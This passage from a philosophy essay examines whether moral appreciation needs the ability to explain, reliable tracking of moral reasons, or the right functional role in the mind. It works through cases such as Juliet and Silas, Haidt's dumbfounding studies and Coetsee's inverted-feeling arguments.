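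Sliwa argues that Julie can advise others, as someone might expect of a person with moral understanding. If you ask Julie how to handle a quarrelsome relative at a family reunion, she asks who else will be there and how these quarrels usually go, rather than lecturing you. Her questions make you notice things you had overlooked, until you can see what to do. Sliwa also quotes George Orwell's account of an execution in Burma. Orwell watched the prisoner step aside to avoid a puddle on the way to the gallows, and saw the "unspeakable wrongness" of killing a healthy man. He came to understand something about capital punishment without reasoning his way to it.

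These examples make the demand for explanations look too strong. Still, Julie's well-chosen questions suggest that she can pick out what matters in a new case, which is a large part of what Hills wanted. Unlike Juliet, Julie also believes that what she is doing is right. On Sliwa's own account, moral understanding is the ability to gain moral knowledge, and moral knowledge uses moral concepts. So Julie's case shows that people can understand morality without being able to explain it, but not that they can appreciate a moral reason without any moral belief.

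Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, comes closer to Juliet's case. Nobody can understand why an act is right if it isn't right, so people who weigh their reasons sensibly but reach the wrong answer can't have this kind of understanding. Anna, a journalist about to leave for a dangerous region, decides that the right thing is not to tell her family, even if she has to lie. If she is mistaken, she still sees that lying counts against her plan and that sparing her parents sleepless nights counts in favour of it. Dishaw concludes that one important kind of moral understanding is understanding how a consideration bears on what to do.

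A person can have this kind of understanding without being able to explain why the consideration matters. Suppose you wake on Sunday, wonder whether to go jogging, and remember that you promised to help a friend move house. You stop thinking about jogging and start thinking about what to wear for carrying furniture. As Dishaw points out, you needn't know why promises give people reasons, and in some cases there may be no explanation to know. This kind of understanding suits appreciation better than Hills's does, because it allows for mistakes about what to do.

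### People who cannot say why

According to *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt 2001), explanations are also less trustworthy than the discursive account needs them to be, because moral judgments generally come from quick, emotional intuitions and people find reasons for them afterwards. Haidt's best-known evidence is how people respond to a story about another Julie, who is travelling in France with her brother Mark. The two decide to have sex. They use contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret, and come to no harm. Most people say at once that this was wrong. They bring up inbreeding, then remember the contraception, and bring up emotional damage, then remember that there wasn't any. In the end, many say that they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is.

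Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, interviewed thirty people to study this reaction. Besides the story about the siblings, they used one about a woman who works in a pathology lab and cooks and eats a piece of a body donated for research. They wrote both stories to be harmless. For comparison, they used harmless acts that put people off for non-moral reasons, such as drinking juice after someone has dipped a sterilised cockroach in it. They also used a standard dilemma, on which people usually have plenty to say, about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. An interviewer argued against whatever the participants said. The researchers defined moral dumbfounding as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons", and reported that the supposedly harmless moral stories produced it.

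They also repeated the basic design while giving half the participants a distracting task. According to the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, the distraction produced more dumbfounding but didn't change people's judgments. One would expect this if finding reasons takes effort and judging doesn't.

The evidence for this influential finding was thin. The original study came out as a departmental report at Lund University, and as late as 2018 a doctoral thesis from Limerick, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, described it as the only direct evidence for dumbfounding. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) doubted that the participants lacked reasons. A reader may not believe the story's assurance that no harm was done, or may think that incest is wrong whether or not it does harm. Either is a reason, even if the interviewer won't accept it. When Royzman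 and colleagues tried to replicate the effect, they found only 14 people without supporting reasons. Only 3 of these disapproved of the siblings' actions, and just one of the three was stubborn and puzzled about it.

So true dumbfounding may be rare. Even if it were common, we would learn little about Juliet from it. Haidt's team tried to choose stories with no harm to point to. People who can't name a reason against a harmless act may fail because there isn't one, whereas Benvolio's pain is a good reason. But the studies do raise a doubt about Dez. If people sometimes give several reasons, abandon each one, and keep the verdict, then those reasons probably didn't produce it, and her fluent talk about fairness is weaker evidence than it seemed.

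### Principles in the background

In *Morphological rationalism and the psychology of moral judgment*, Horgan and Timmons reply to Haidt that a moral principle can help to produce a person's judgment without the person thinking of it. In their view, the information in the principle is part of the standing structure of the person's cognitive system and works automatically. Grammar is roughly similar. Native English speakers say "a big red ball" rather than "a red big ball", though few could state the rule.

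In their book proposal *Illuminating Reasons*, Horgan and Timmons compare moral judgment to getting a joke. Even a moderately clever joke depends on a lot of background, almost none of which comes to mind as we laugh. Yet this background affects the experience, because we don't find ourselves laughing and wondering why. They call this effect "chromatic illumination", after the way lamps outside a scene can colour everything in it.

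Horgan and Timmons's moral example is Nicholas, a professor with an article due tomorrow. It is the day before the logic exam, and he is slipping off to the library when he sees Tom, a struggling student, coming up the stairs. Tom hasn't seen him. Nicholas hesitates briefly, then unlocks his office and goes back in. He knows that Tom needs at least a C to graduate and has a job waiting, that Tom has missed appointments but is decent enough, and that the editors can probably live with a late article. Hardly any of this crosses his mind. But he could answer questions about all of it, and Horgan and Timmons think he would even offer a principle, roughly that a student's future matters more than a less important commitment. He would say that the principle explains what he did, but deny that he had rehearsed it in his head.

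Horgan and Timmons say that people experience their judgments and their stated reasons as fitting together without any jarring, and they take this as evidence for their view. This is weaker evidence than they suppose, because a confabulated reason may fit just as smoothly. They admit that people make up explanations of their own past actions, and answer that people are normally good at describing their current experience. But whether a principle produced Nicholas's decision isn't a fact about his current experience. It would be more useful to find out whether he would have gone back for one of the manipulative students in the same class.

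Even so, they have shown how the discursive account could survive Haidt's attack. They may also have shown how it could cover Juliet, if she is like the speaker who follows a rule she can't state. Perhaps she is guided by a principle about hurting people that she has never learned to put into words. A defender who says this no longer requires an agent to articulate her reason, but still requires her to draw inferences. He then has to explain why a *moral* principle guides Juliet rather than a built-in dislike of blood. He will presumably point to the conclusions she would draw, for example that Tybalt should stop even if she were out of the room.

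### Silas and the moral expert

But drawing the right conclusions may not be enough. To show this, Coetsee imagines a moral expert presenting Silas with a complete statement of the correct moral theory. Silas believes all of it, and his inferences come to match those of the theory. When told that Benvolio is in pain, he works through the steps as if running an algorithm and concludes that helping Benvolio is the moral thing to do. He could explain his reasoning better than anyone else in Verona. But he doesn't experience helping as something demanded of him, or feel that the pain has any bearing on what to do. In Coetsee's view, he appreciates the pain at best as a reason to *believe* that helping is moral.

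Silas is much better off than Eleanor. He has the whole theory, so he can deal with the fish and the happier animals, and he seems to have all six of Hills's abilities. It doesn't seem to matter that he took the theory on trust. Hills discusses Howell's worry that people who take moral beliefs on trust may not be moved by them, or may not "see" the rightness that others see. Howell counts this as a character flaw, but allows that they may still have moral knowledge. Hills answers that people can also be unmoved by moral beliefs they form for themselves. Someone might just see that helping the needy is right and not care very much. Silas could have worked out the theory on his own and been no more like Juliet.

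Perhaps Silas appreciates the reason but doesn't care. Dishaw considers this possibility with the example of a ruthless hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a drug that many people desperately need and raise its price. The manager knows that this would be wrong, and why: he couldn't justify it to the people who could no longer afford the drug. He thinks, "So what?" He believes that he should do whatever makes the most money, so he goes ahead. Dishaw compares him with a manager who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price because it would be wrong, but then gives in to greed. The greedy manager has a problem with his motivation. Whatever is wrong with the ruthless manager's motives, Dishaw thinks he also has a failure of understanding, because he knows that raising the price would be wrong but doesn't conclude that he shouldn't do it.

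One might object that the ruthless manager can't understand why raising the price is wrong, since he doesn't seem to know what wrongness is. Dishaw replies that we can often explain why something has a property that we only partly understand. Alice can understand that Zoe became an ophthalmologist because the job pays well and helps people, even if Alice doesn't know that ophthalmologists are doctors. Similarly, the manager can know what makes his plan wrong without seeing what its wrongness means for him.

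The comparison shows that Silas's story can be read in two ways. He may conclude that he should stop Tybalt but not bother to, in which case he lacks only motivation. Or he may conclude that stopping Tybalt is the moral thing to do, and then decide what to do as though that conclusion were irrelevant. Coetsee's description fits the second reading much better. She also can't be relying on his lack of motivation, because she allows that someone might appreciate a moral reason without wanting to act on it.

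If that is what is wrong with Silas, though, a defender of the discursive account has an answer. Silas fails to draw one of the most typical conclusions that people draw from moral reasons. Coetsee's formula mentions conclusions about matters such as moral obligation. The defender can add that the agent must also be disposed to use the consideration in deciding what to do, which is one of the conditions Dishaw suggests for understanding how a consideration bears on action. Silas would then fail a test that doesn't mention feelings.

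Coetsee could change the story again and let Silas draw the practical conclusion as well. Silas now decides that he should stop Tybalt because Benvolio is in pain, and he drops what he is doing to go and stop him, still without feeling that anything calls on him to do it. But this Silas seems like a cold man with good judgment, no longer blind to the reason. If he only reads "I should" off the theory like his other results, then he hasn't really decided anything, and the amended account still excludes him. However, the defender's account is no longer very discursive. He has dropped the requirement that an agent put the reason into words in order to include Juliet, and he excludes Silas by appealing to what a thought does in someone's mind.

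## Is it enough to detect moral reasons reliably?

The defender of the discursive account ended up relying on what a thought does in someone's mind. On the causal-tracking account, what a thought is about depends instead on what causes it. Juliet can't say that Benvolio's pain is a moral reason, but something in her reacts to it, and might react the same way to a theft or a broken promise. If this reaction regularly occurs when there is a moral reason and seldom otherwise, perhaps it is about moral reasons, regardless of what Juliet can say.

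### From tree rings to thoughts

Each year's growth normally causes one ring in a tree's trunk, so twelve rings in a stump indicate that the tree lived for twelve years, even if nobody counts them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes how philosophers since the 1970s have tried to explain what thoughts are about in a similar way. Roughly, a thought is about dogs because dogs cause thoughts of that type. Dennis Stampe, who helped start this project, considered a photograph of one of two identical twins. It looks equally like both sisters, but it is a photograph of Judy because Judy, not Trudy, played the right part in producing it.

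Thoughts, unlike tree rings, can be false. Suppose a certain brain state occurs when you see a dog, but also when you see a fox a long way off in bad light. In the second case, you seem to think, wrongly, that there is a dog. But if the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about dogs or foxes, and you have made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and causal theories differ mainly in how they try to solve it.

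Fred Dretske began with a very strict notion of indication. Another introduction called *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports his 1981 condition that a state represents something only if the probability of that thing, given the state, is 1. To make room for error, he held that a state can acquire the function of indicating dogs while a learner is being trained, so that if a fox sets it off later, that is an error. Fodor objected that a distant fox would also have set the state off if it had turned up just before the training finished, so we could just as well say that the learner had learned to detect dogs or foxes. Replying that the teacher had dogs in mind explains what one person's thought is about by appealing to somebody else's.

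Fodor's own solution is that mistakes depend on correct uses and not the other way round. Foxes set off the dog state only because dogs do and foxes can look like dogs. If dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too. But if better glasses kept foxes from fooling you, dogs would still set it off. Critics ask why the fox connection should depend on the dog connection unless the state already meant "dog".

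Ruth Millikan appeals to evolution. Suppose some rabbits are born with neurons that fire, more or less reliably, when a dog is near, and that make the rabbit freeze. These rabbits survive more often and pass the neurons on. A realistic model of a dog would also set the neurons off, but their function is to detect dogs, because dogs are what eat rabbits. On this theory, the neurons can have that function even if they are often wrong, since freezing at a shadow only wastes some time, while a rabbit that misses a dog may die.

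### Nurses, card players and children

As Coetsee states it, the causal-tracking account applies this idea to moral reasons. It requires only a type of state that reliably varies with those reasons, so a particular reaction can be mistaken. If Benvolio is faking his pain, for example, Juliet's reaction may still belong to a type that usually corresponds to a moral reason.

Coetsee notes that two existing accounts of moral intuition rely partly on tracking. In one of them, *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?* (Allman and Woodward 2008) compares moral intuition with expertise that people can't fully explain. In one example, a novice nurse was looking after a premature baby who seemed stable, though rather lethargic and a little cooler than before. A more experienced nurse noticed that the baby "just looked funny", with mottled skin and a rounded belly, and told the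 doctor that the baby was in serious trouble. The baby had an early infection that would probably have killed her. The experienced nurse had seen many babies and had later learned from tests which were ill. This made her judgment accurate, although she might not have been able to state a rule.

Allman and Woodward's other example is a gambling experiment with several packs of cards, some of which lose money in the long run. Players learn to avoid the bad packs before they can say why, and electrical changes in their skin show an aversion to those packs even earlier. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in emotion, lack these skin responses and keep drawing from the bad packs, some even after they realise they are losing.

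Moral intuition may work similarly. Allman and Woodward compare the revulsion someone might feel at the photographs of abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib to an alarm bell. The revulsion may be a response to something morally important or to a prejudice, and we can't tell which by examining the feeling. They trust such feelings more when experience of real cases has shaped them, so they would take John McCain's intuitions about torture more seriously than Dick Cheney's.

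But the nurse could learn from tests which babies were ill, and people have no comparable test for which acts are wrong. Allman and Woodward partly avoid this problem by concentrating on things that are relevant on any plausible moral theory, such as what other people intend and whether they will feel humiliated. We get feedback about these, because misjudging people's feelings often has consequences. However, someone can become very good at detecting humiliation without seeing it as a reason to stop. According to Allman and Woodward, the interrogators in Iraq used certain techniques precisely because prisoners would find them degrading. The interrogators may have underestimated how degrading the techniques were, but more accurate knowledge would also have helped them to humiliate people.

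Peter Railton's account of learning is broader. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, treats the emotional system as a flexible learning system that keeps updating its assessment of what is good or bad in a situation. He rejects the view that moral intuitions are push-button reactions, and he calls the fit that this learning produces between people's responses and the world "attunement". Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, compares moral learning with the way a rat learns a maze. While the rat rests, its brain replays routes through the maze and begins to construct shortcuts the rat has never taken. Railton thinks that children likewise build models of the people around them, including how things look from other people's points of view, and that these models can take children beyond what anyone has taught them. For example, some children from meat-eating families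 refuse to eat meat from about the age of six, and say they want to reduce the suffering of animals.

Attunement depends on people's experience. Railton suggests that children who grow up in a prejudiced society learn its prejudices in much the same way as they learn everything else about it, and that even members of a despised group often learn to think badly of their own group. His critics in philosophy and psychology mostly question how far we should trust the results of such learning. Greene (2017) replies that some intuitions we experience as a sense of duty may only reflect the limits of emotional learning. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* accepts that the learning is sophisticated, but denies that philosophers may therefore rely on their intuitions without giving reasons to trust them.

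These disputes are about whether our moral intuitions are accurate. Coetsee asks instead what makes an intuition a case of appreciating a moral reason, and neither learning account explains this by tracking alone. Allman and Woodward think that recognising someone's humiliation by simulating it in ourselves directs our attention to it and tends to make us want it to stop. Railton counts learning as moral only if it leads people to take harm and benefit to others seriously for their own sake. He distinguishes being upset by another person's pain from being concerned to relieve it, and cites evidence that people who are especially prone to being upset are more likely to withdraw when helping would require a sacrifice. Someone who merely found pain unsettling would not meet his standard, however reliably she detected it.

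### A perfect detector

That person is very close to the version of Silas whom Coetsee uses against the causal-tracking account. When this Silas sees Tybalt hit Benvolio, he represents the pain by a type of state that also occurs when he sees a murder or a theft. The match between this state and moral reasons is a piece of evolutionary luck. Whatever sets it off leaves him "weirded out", and so he tries to coax Tybalt to stop. The argument has five steps:

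1. Two situations can't differ in the moral reasons they contain unless they also differ in some other way. If it is wrong to hit Benvolio but not to hit a punchbag, there must be some further difference between them, such as that Benvolio feels pain.
2. Moral reasons therefore depend on other properties, which philosophers call base properties.
3. A mechanism could respond to these base properties without registering that they matter morally.
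4. Since the base properties settle which moral reasons there are, such a mechanism would also track moral reasons.
5. Silas could have this mechanism and still not appreciate Benvolio's pain as a moral reason. So tracking isn't sufficient for appreciation.

Detectors of this kind are familiar outside ethics. A security light comes on when a person approaches because it responds to warmth and movement, but nobody thinks it represents the person as a person. Disgust at rotten meat helped protect people from bacteria long before anyone knew that bacteria existed.

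Silas's detector might seem not good enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he passes 1,000 scenes in Verona and that 200 of them contain a moral reason to step in. His detector fires in 95% of those 200 scenes, giving 190 hits, and in 5% of the other 800, giving 40 false alarms. It is therefore right in 190 of the 230 scenes where it fires, or about 83%. Many people would call that reliable, but it falls well short of Dretske's 1981 condition.

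If Silas moved to a quieter town, where only 20 scenes in 1,000 contained such a reason, the same detector would fire 68 times and be right only 19 times, or about 28%. It would be strange if moving could stop him from appreciating moral reasons, so a defender of the account has to say in which surroundings the detector must be reliable. But suppose the detector never misses and never gives a false alarm in any town. Silas would then be weirded out by exactly the right scenes, but he would still see Benvolio's pain just as he did before.

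A follower of Fodor might reply that Silas's state isn't about moral reasons. Moral reasons set it off only because injuries and the other base properties do, so it represents the base properties. This seems a fair description of Silas, but Juliet also reacts to Benvolio's injury. To show that her state is about the moral reason, we would have to see whether she still reacted to a scene with all the same base properties but no moral reason. According to the first step of Coetsee's argument, no such scene is possible. Juliet might not mind seeing a dentist hurt a willing patient, but the consent and the treatment are also base properties, and Silas's perfect detector takes account of them.

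### Is there a pattern to detect?

A more serious doubt is whether Silas could have this detector at all. In 1981 John McDowell argued that the things a moral or other evaluative word applies to may have nothing in common that an outsider could recognise. It can be unkind to read out someone's letter, to finish a stammerer's sentence, or to say nothing at all. These acts look quite different, and perhaps only someone who at least partly understands the outlook of the people who call them unkind can see what unites them. Philosophers call this the shapelessness of the evaluative.

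If McDowell is right, step 3 is much harder to accept than it looks. A mechanism that responded to screams and blood would detect many assaults, but theft is harder. A man taking a coat from a peg looks much the same whether he owns it, has borrowed it, has mistaken it for his own, or is stealing it. Evolution is very unlikely to have given Silas a mechanism that sorted all these cases correctly and also detected wrongs his ancestors never encountered, such as reading someone's email.

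Even so, a mechanism that gives the right answer in every case doesn't seem impossible. If the base properties settle what moral reasons there are, such a mechanism involves no contradiction, even if nobody could write down the rule it follows. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith also argue against shapelessness that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, so there must be some pattern to pick up. McDowell's supporters can reply that learners pick up the pattern by coming to share the outlook.

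Silas could detect moral reasons reliably without a miracle if he can copy people who already have that outlook. He might have spent his childhood watching Juliet and becoming uneasy whenever she looked upset, until the same scenes made him uneasy even when she wasn't there. He would probably still make mistakes in unfamiliar cases, but so do people who appreciate moral reasons. Detectors of moral features inside language models raise a similar question, since the models learn from what people have written.

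So McDowell's point doesn't rescue the causal-tracking account, which is a claim about what appreciation is and therefore has to hold in far-fetched cases too. It does suggest that reliable tracking is good evidence of appreciation in ordinary life. If a person keeps getting new and difficult cases right, she probably has some grasp of why the relevant considerations matter. Some evidence from brain damage also suggests that tracking and appreciation go together. Allman and Woodward describe a patient whose frontal lobes were damaged early in life. She watched a concentration camp survivor describe how he and two other boys had promised to stick together, but he and one of the boys were too frightened to protest when soldiers shot the third for limping. Most people expect the survivor to feel guilt or shame. The patient listed pain, anger and sadness, and thought the choice acceptable because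 either three people would die or just one. Her emotional deficit seems to have made her notice fewer of the relevant considerations, whereas Silas is supposed to notice them all. But a single patient can't show that emotion and tracking must go together.

### What the state is for

Coetsee says her story about Silas draws on Millikan, but a follower of Millikan would want to know more about how Silas's strange feeling evolved. On Millikan's theory, what a signal represents depends on how other creatures, or other parts of the same creature, use it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. The slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving has benefited beavers only when danger was present.

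Suppose that Silas's ancestors found fights weird, and that this made them break fights up. What the feeling represents depends on why breaking up fights helped them survive. If it helped because their families needed allies, then the feeling represents a threat to an alliance, and we can explain this without appealing to moral reasons. And if, as Coetsee says, the match with moral reasons is a coincidence, then tracking them was never the feeling's function, and Millikan need not accept that it represents them.

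This answers Silas better than asking for more accuracy does. But Juliet is his cousin, and if her distress at Benvolio's pain evolved in the same way as his unease, it should represent the same thing, so the amended account excludes her too. Its defender could say that Juliet's response, unlike Silas's, acquired its function through learning, as Dretske proposed, but Silas might have had the same training. A more promising reply is that the cousins use their states differently. Juliet worries about Benvolio afterwards, blames Tybalt, and would feel guilty if she had walked away, whereas Silas only wants the weirdness to stop. This reply distinguishes them by the effects of their states rather than by what the states track.

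### Tracking the wrong things

Coetsee rejects tracking as a sufficient condition for appreciation but allows that it may be a necessary one. This concession is larger than it seems, because appreciation, as she defines it, can be mistaken. Her account easily handles occasional errors. But suppose that Tybalt has learned from everyone around him to appreciate a slight to his family as a moral reason to hit people. His error is systematic, because this type of state occurs whenever someone insults his family, and insults are not moral reasons for violence.

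A defender may answer that the same type of state also occurs in Tybalt when somebody breaks a promise or hurts a child, so that the type as a whole tracks moral reasons fairly well. But the defender must then explain what makes his reactions to the insult and to the broken promise states of the same type. If the answer is that he takes both to be moral reasons, the explanation is circular. If the answer is that they have the same effects, or feel the same, the defender relies on the functional-role account or the phenomenal account. Perhaps someone who never responded to any genuine moral reason wouldn't count as having a moral outlook. Even so, appreciation would require only some overlap with the truth, which is much less than reliable tracking.

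The causal theorists discussed earlier might not mind this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stampe, Dretske and Fodor meant their conditions to be sufficient for representing something, not necessary. One reason not to claim that they are necessary is that people can think about things that don't exist, such as unicorns. Angela Mendelovici adds that people could misrepresent things reliably. They might always represent certain objects as intrinsically heavy, although nothing has that property, and would then mistakenly expect those objects to be hard to lift on the moon. Similarly, some philosophers believe that there are no moral reasons. If that is right, people such as Juliet are mistaken, but they still take pain to be a moral reason. A theory of how the mind represents things shouldn't settle by itself whether moral reasons exist.

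A well-known argument by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons also separates moral thought from what it tracks. It builds on Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid people there call "water" is another chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. Putnam held that their word "water" refers to XYZ, so they and we are talking about different things when we use it. In the early 1990s Horgan and Timmons asked whether moral words work in the same way. On their Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to decide how to act and to judge one another. Suppose that our use of these words ultimately responds to the consequences of acts, while theirs responds to whether acts break certain rules, perhaps because they are more prone to guilt and less to sympathy. If moral words referred to whatever regulated their use, we and they would be talking about different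 things when we argued about whether to tell a lie. Horgan and Timmons think it is much more natural to say that we would disagree.

Their argument concerns what public words refer to, so it doesn't apply directly to Juliet, who has no word for what she sees in Benvolio's pain. Janice Dowell has also questioned whether our intuitions are good evidence of what words mean in a language that none of us speaks. Still, the argument is useful to compare with Coetsee's. Silas tracks the same things as Juliet without appreciating them as moral reasons, while the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth track different things from us and yet seem to think morally. They resemble us in how they use their moral judgments when they decide what to do, blame others and feel guilty themselves.

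## Is it enough that the thought plays the right role in the mind?

The people of Moral Twin Earth seem to count as thinking morally because of how they use their moral judgments. On the functional-role account, Juliet's thought about Benvolio's pain is likewise about a moral reason because of what causes it and what it leads her to think, want and do.

### The mermaid and the fork

Coetsee illustrates the idea with the mermaid Ariel, who mistakes a fork for a hairbrush. She thinks of the fork when her hair is tangled, and brushes her hair with it when she has it in her hand. Other people think of and use hairbrushes in the same way, so on this theory Ariel represents the fork as a hairbrush. The theory can easily account for her mistake, whereas causal theorists had to work hard to explain how a state caused by foxes could wrongly represent them as dogs.

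Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, sets out the general theory that the meaning of a representation is its role in a person's mental life, for example in perceiving, thinking and deciding, much as one might say that the meaning of a word is how people use it. "And" is an easy case. If someone is ready to go from "it's raining" and "it's cold" to "it's raining and it's cold", and back to either half, she seems to know everything about what "and" means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives a similar account of the concept of a vixen, which a person has if she is prepared to conclude that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal.

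According to Block, a thought's role also includes the effects it would have had in other circumstances. So two people may have behaved alike all their lives and still have thoughts with different roles, because one of them would have acted differently in a situation that never came up.

Gilbert Harman, whose version appears in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, points out that most whole thoughts have no regular role. For example, hardly anyone has ever believed that he has bathed in Coca-Cola. The belief still has a definite content because its concepts have regular roles elsewhere, in perception, in inference, and in the practical reasoning that leads to action. So if Juliet has a way of representing things as moral reasons, it should also show up when she hears about a theft or a broken promise, since the whole thought that Benvolio's pain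 is a reason for Tybalt to stop may have no usual effects to look for.

Coetsee's functional-role account applies the theory to moral reasons. It requires Juliet's thought to play the internal causal role typical of representations of moral reasons. Harman would object to "internal" because his roles include relations to things in the world, past and future. On his version, Juliet's thought would also have to be suitably connected to injuries and thefts, so tracking them would be part of the role. This requirement would not exclude Silas, because we can suppose his detector is as accurate as we like.

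### What the role includes

Coetsee invites her readers to supply whatever profile they favour. She mentions only that Silas rushes to help as quickly as Juliet, attends to the same features, and punishes Tybalt as she would. For Juliet, a fuller profile might run like this:

- She notices that Benvolio is hurt sooner than people who care less, and her mind keeps going back to it.
- She weighs his pain against other things, such as the danger of getting between the two men, and a broken jaw counts for more than a bruise.
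- She tries to stop Tybalt and, if talking fails, tries something else.
- She is angry with Tybalt, but less angry if he hit Benvolio by accident.
- If she had walked away, she would feel guilty and want to make it up to Benvolio.
- She would stop objecting if the men turned out to be rehearsing a play, but not if she could simply leave and never hear of the matter again.

Juliet can do all this while calling herself a softie, so the account includes her without requiring her to explain anything. It also covers Tybalt, who may brood over an insult, think less of relatives who let it pass, and be ashamed to let it pass himself. His thought about the insult plays much the same role as Juliet's thought about the pain, so he can appreciate the insult as a moral reason even though it isn't one. The causal-tracking account could allow for this only by borrowing from other accounts.

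This account must specify which of a thought's effects belong to its role. Block mentions that happy thoughts may strengthen a person's immune system, and nobody would say that this is part of what the thoughts mean. If the sight of Benvolio raises Juliet's blood pressure, that is presumably irrelevant too. Mistakes are harder to deal with. People often care less about pain that is far away, or about the tenth beggar of the morning. If the role consists of whatever people typically do, then growing tired of beggars is part of appreciating their need. If it consists only of what people do when they respond well, the account relies on the notion of responding well to reasons, which it was supposed to help explain. Block describes a possible solution, which is to idealise the role by leaving out error, much as the laws of free fall leave out friction. But he admits that the theory is more of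 a framework, and that its supporters disagree about which causes and effects count.

Defenders of this view also have to decide how much of the role a person needs. Suppose Juliet has an aunt who helps everyone and blames nobody. If every item on the list were essential, the aunt could not appreciate a moral reason. Block suggests that similar meanings may be good enough for most purposes, and defenders could likewise accept closely similar roles. This doesn't affect Coetsee's argument much, because she is willing to grant that Silas meets every item on the list.

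### Desire and reward

Coetsee attributes something like the functional-role account to Simon Blackburn, Allan Gibbard, and Arpaly and Schroeder. Blackburn and Gibbard are non-cognitivists, who explain moral judgments as favourable or unfavourable attitudes rather than beliefs about moral facts. On this view, appreciating Benvolio's pain as a moral reason means being in favour of helping him in light of it. But people are in favour of many things, including their own football teams, so a non-cognitivist has to say which of these attitudes are moral. One answer is that the moral ones have a distinctive role in how people think and act.

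*In Praise of Desire* (Arpaly and Schroeder, 2013) holds that acting for moral reasons is acting from an intrinsic desire for what is right or good, meaning a desire for it for its own sake. This is a more complicated case because much depends on what a desire is. The most common theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. If Nora wants tea, she is disposed to put the kettle on. She will probably also enjoy the thought of tea and often think about it, but on this theory she could want tea without doing either.

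The philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman suggests that the theory asks too little. As Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, retells it, Radioman turns on any radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it, and it sounds wrong to say that he wants the radios on. (Coetsee has a similar case, in which thinking of Benvolio triggers a brute compulsion in Silas to send him a get-well card.)

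Arpaly and Schroeder reply that to desire something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward, meaning that it triggers a particular kind of learning. The brain continually predicts how rewarding the next moment will be and compares that prediction with the actual reward. A pleasant surprise strengthens the behaviour that led to it, and a disappointment weakens it. In their example, Juan, a beginning dancer, steps back as his partner comes forward, and she smiles. If her smile triggers a positive learning signal in his brain, then in some sense he wanted her to smile, perhaps because he wants her approval for its own sake.

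On this theory, action, pleasure and attention are common effects of desire, but a desire could exist without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a creature unable to move or feel could then still want sunny days, as long as it could represent them and learn in the right way, and adds that this can be hard to accept. Arpaly and Schroeder would treat what Juliet does and feels as evidence of appreciation, so it is misleading to class them with philosophers who identify appreciation with those actions and feelings. However, Pober notes that scientists define the reward system itself by its inputs and outputs, so Arpaly and Schroeder still rely on a role, though one that is harder to observe. Pober identifies desires with the system's predictions of reward, while Arpaly and Schroeder identify them with how it responds when the reward comes.

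They also require a person to think of the right end in the right way. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *In Praise of Desire*, they think Huck deserves praise if he wants everybody to be treated with respect, but not if he only wants never to turn in a friend. This requirement is demanding, given how much Huck thinks about what Jim has done for him. It also lets them respond to Coetsee's objection about a Silas with a fetish for maximising happiness. They can ask whether he thinks of happiness in the right way, but they then need to explain what that way is. If their explanation again depends on what the thought does in his mind, Coetsee's main argument against the functional-role account applies to it.

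### An itch at the sight of pain

The argument adapts an old puzzle about colour. Two people both call tomatoes red, and both stop at red lights. Could tomatoes nevertheless look to one of them the way grass looks to the other? If so, they differ in how things feel and in nothing that they do. Coetsee swaps moral feelings instead of colours:

1. If the functional-role account is true, anyone whose representation of Benvolio's pain has the right causes and effects appreciates the pain as a moral reason.
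2. We can describe these causes and effects without mentioning how the state feels.
3. A state could have all of them and have the wrong feel.
4. Someone in such a state would not appreciate the pain as a moral reason.
5. So the functional-role account is false.

In her first example, Silas feels itchy whenever he becomes aware that someone is in pain. He senses that he can relieve the itch by stopping the pain, so he tells Tybalt to stop. Coetsee asks us to suppose that this representation has the same role as Juliet's, but Block's point about other circumstances makes this hard to accept. The table illustrates how the cousins might compare if we changed the circumstances one at a time. Its entries are predictions from Coetsee's description, and nobody has run the experiments.

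| What changes | Juliet | Silas, with the itch |
|---|---|---|
| During the fight, someone gives each of them an ointment that stops itching | Goes on trying to stop Tybalt | Loses interest |
| Benvolio recovers, but an allergy keeps the itch going | Is relieved | Goes on looking for a way to stop it |
| A doctor can either heal Benvolio or make the witness forget him | Asks the doctor to heal him | Doesn't mind which |
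| Benvolio was in pain all last week and hid it | Wishes she had known | Is glad that he didn't know |

The ointment may seem unfair to Silas, since it removes his feeling but not Juliet's. Suppose a pill would remove Juliet's distress, along with any sense that the pain gives her a reason to act. She might well stop helping after taking it. But she would refuse it if taking it meant leaving Benvolio to Tybalt, because the pill would do nothing for Benvolio. Silas would gladly use the ointment, since he was only trying to stop the itch.

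So the itchy Silas is not a functional duplicate of Juliet, and a functionalist can agree that he doesn't appreciate the reason. Arpaly and Schroeder can agree too, because if relief from the itch drives his learning, then he wants relief for its own sake and wants Benvolio to recover only as a means to it.

### Wired from birth

Coetsee's second example avoids this problem. She imagines that we wire Silas at birth with every disposition of a typical moral agent, but attach those dispositions to different feelings. He finds things unseemly and is weirded out when we would feel indignation, and he feels arousal and titillation when we would feel moral admiration. He isn't helping Benvolio in order to feel titillated. An ointment for titillation would make no more difference to him than Juliet's pill would make to her, and if the doctor offered him a choice, he would choose to have Benvolio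 healed. The two cousins now match in every row of the table.

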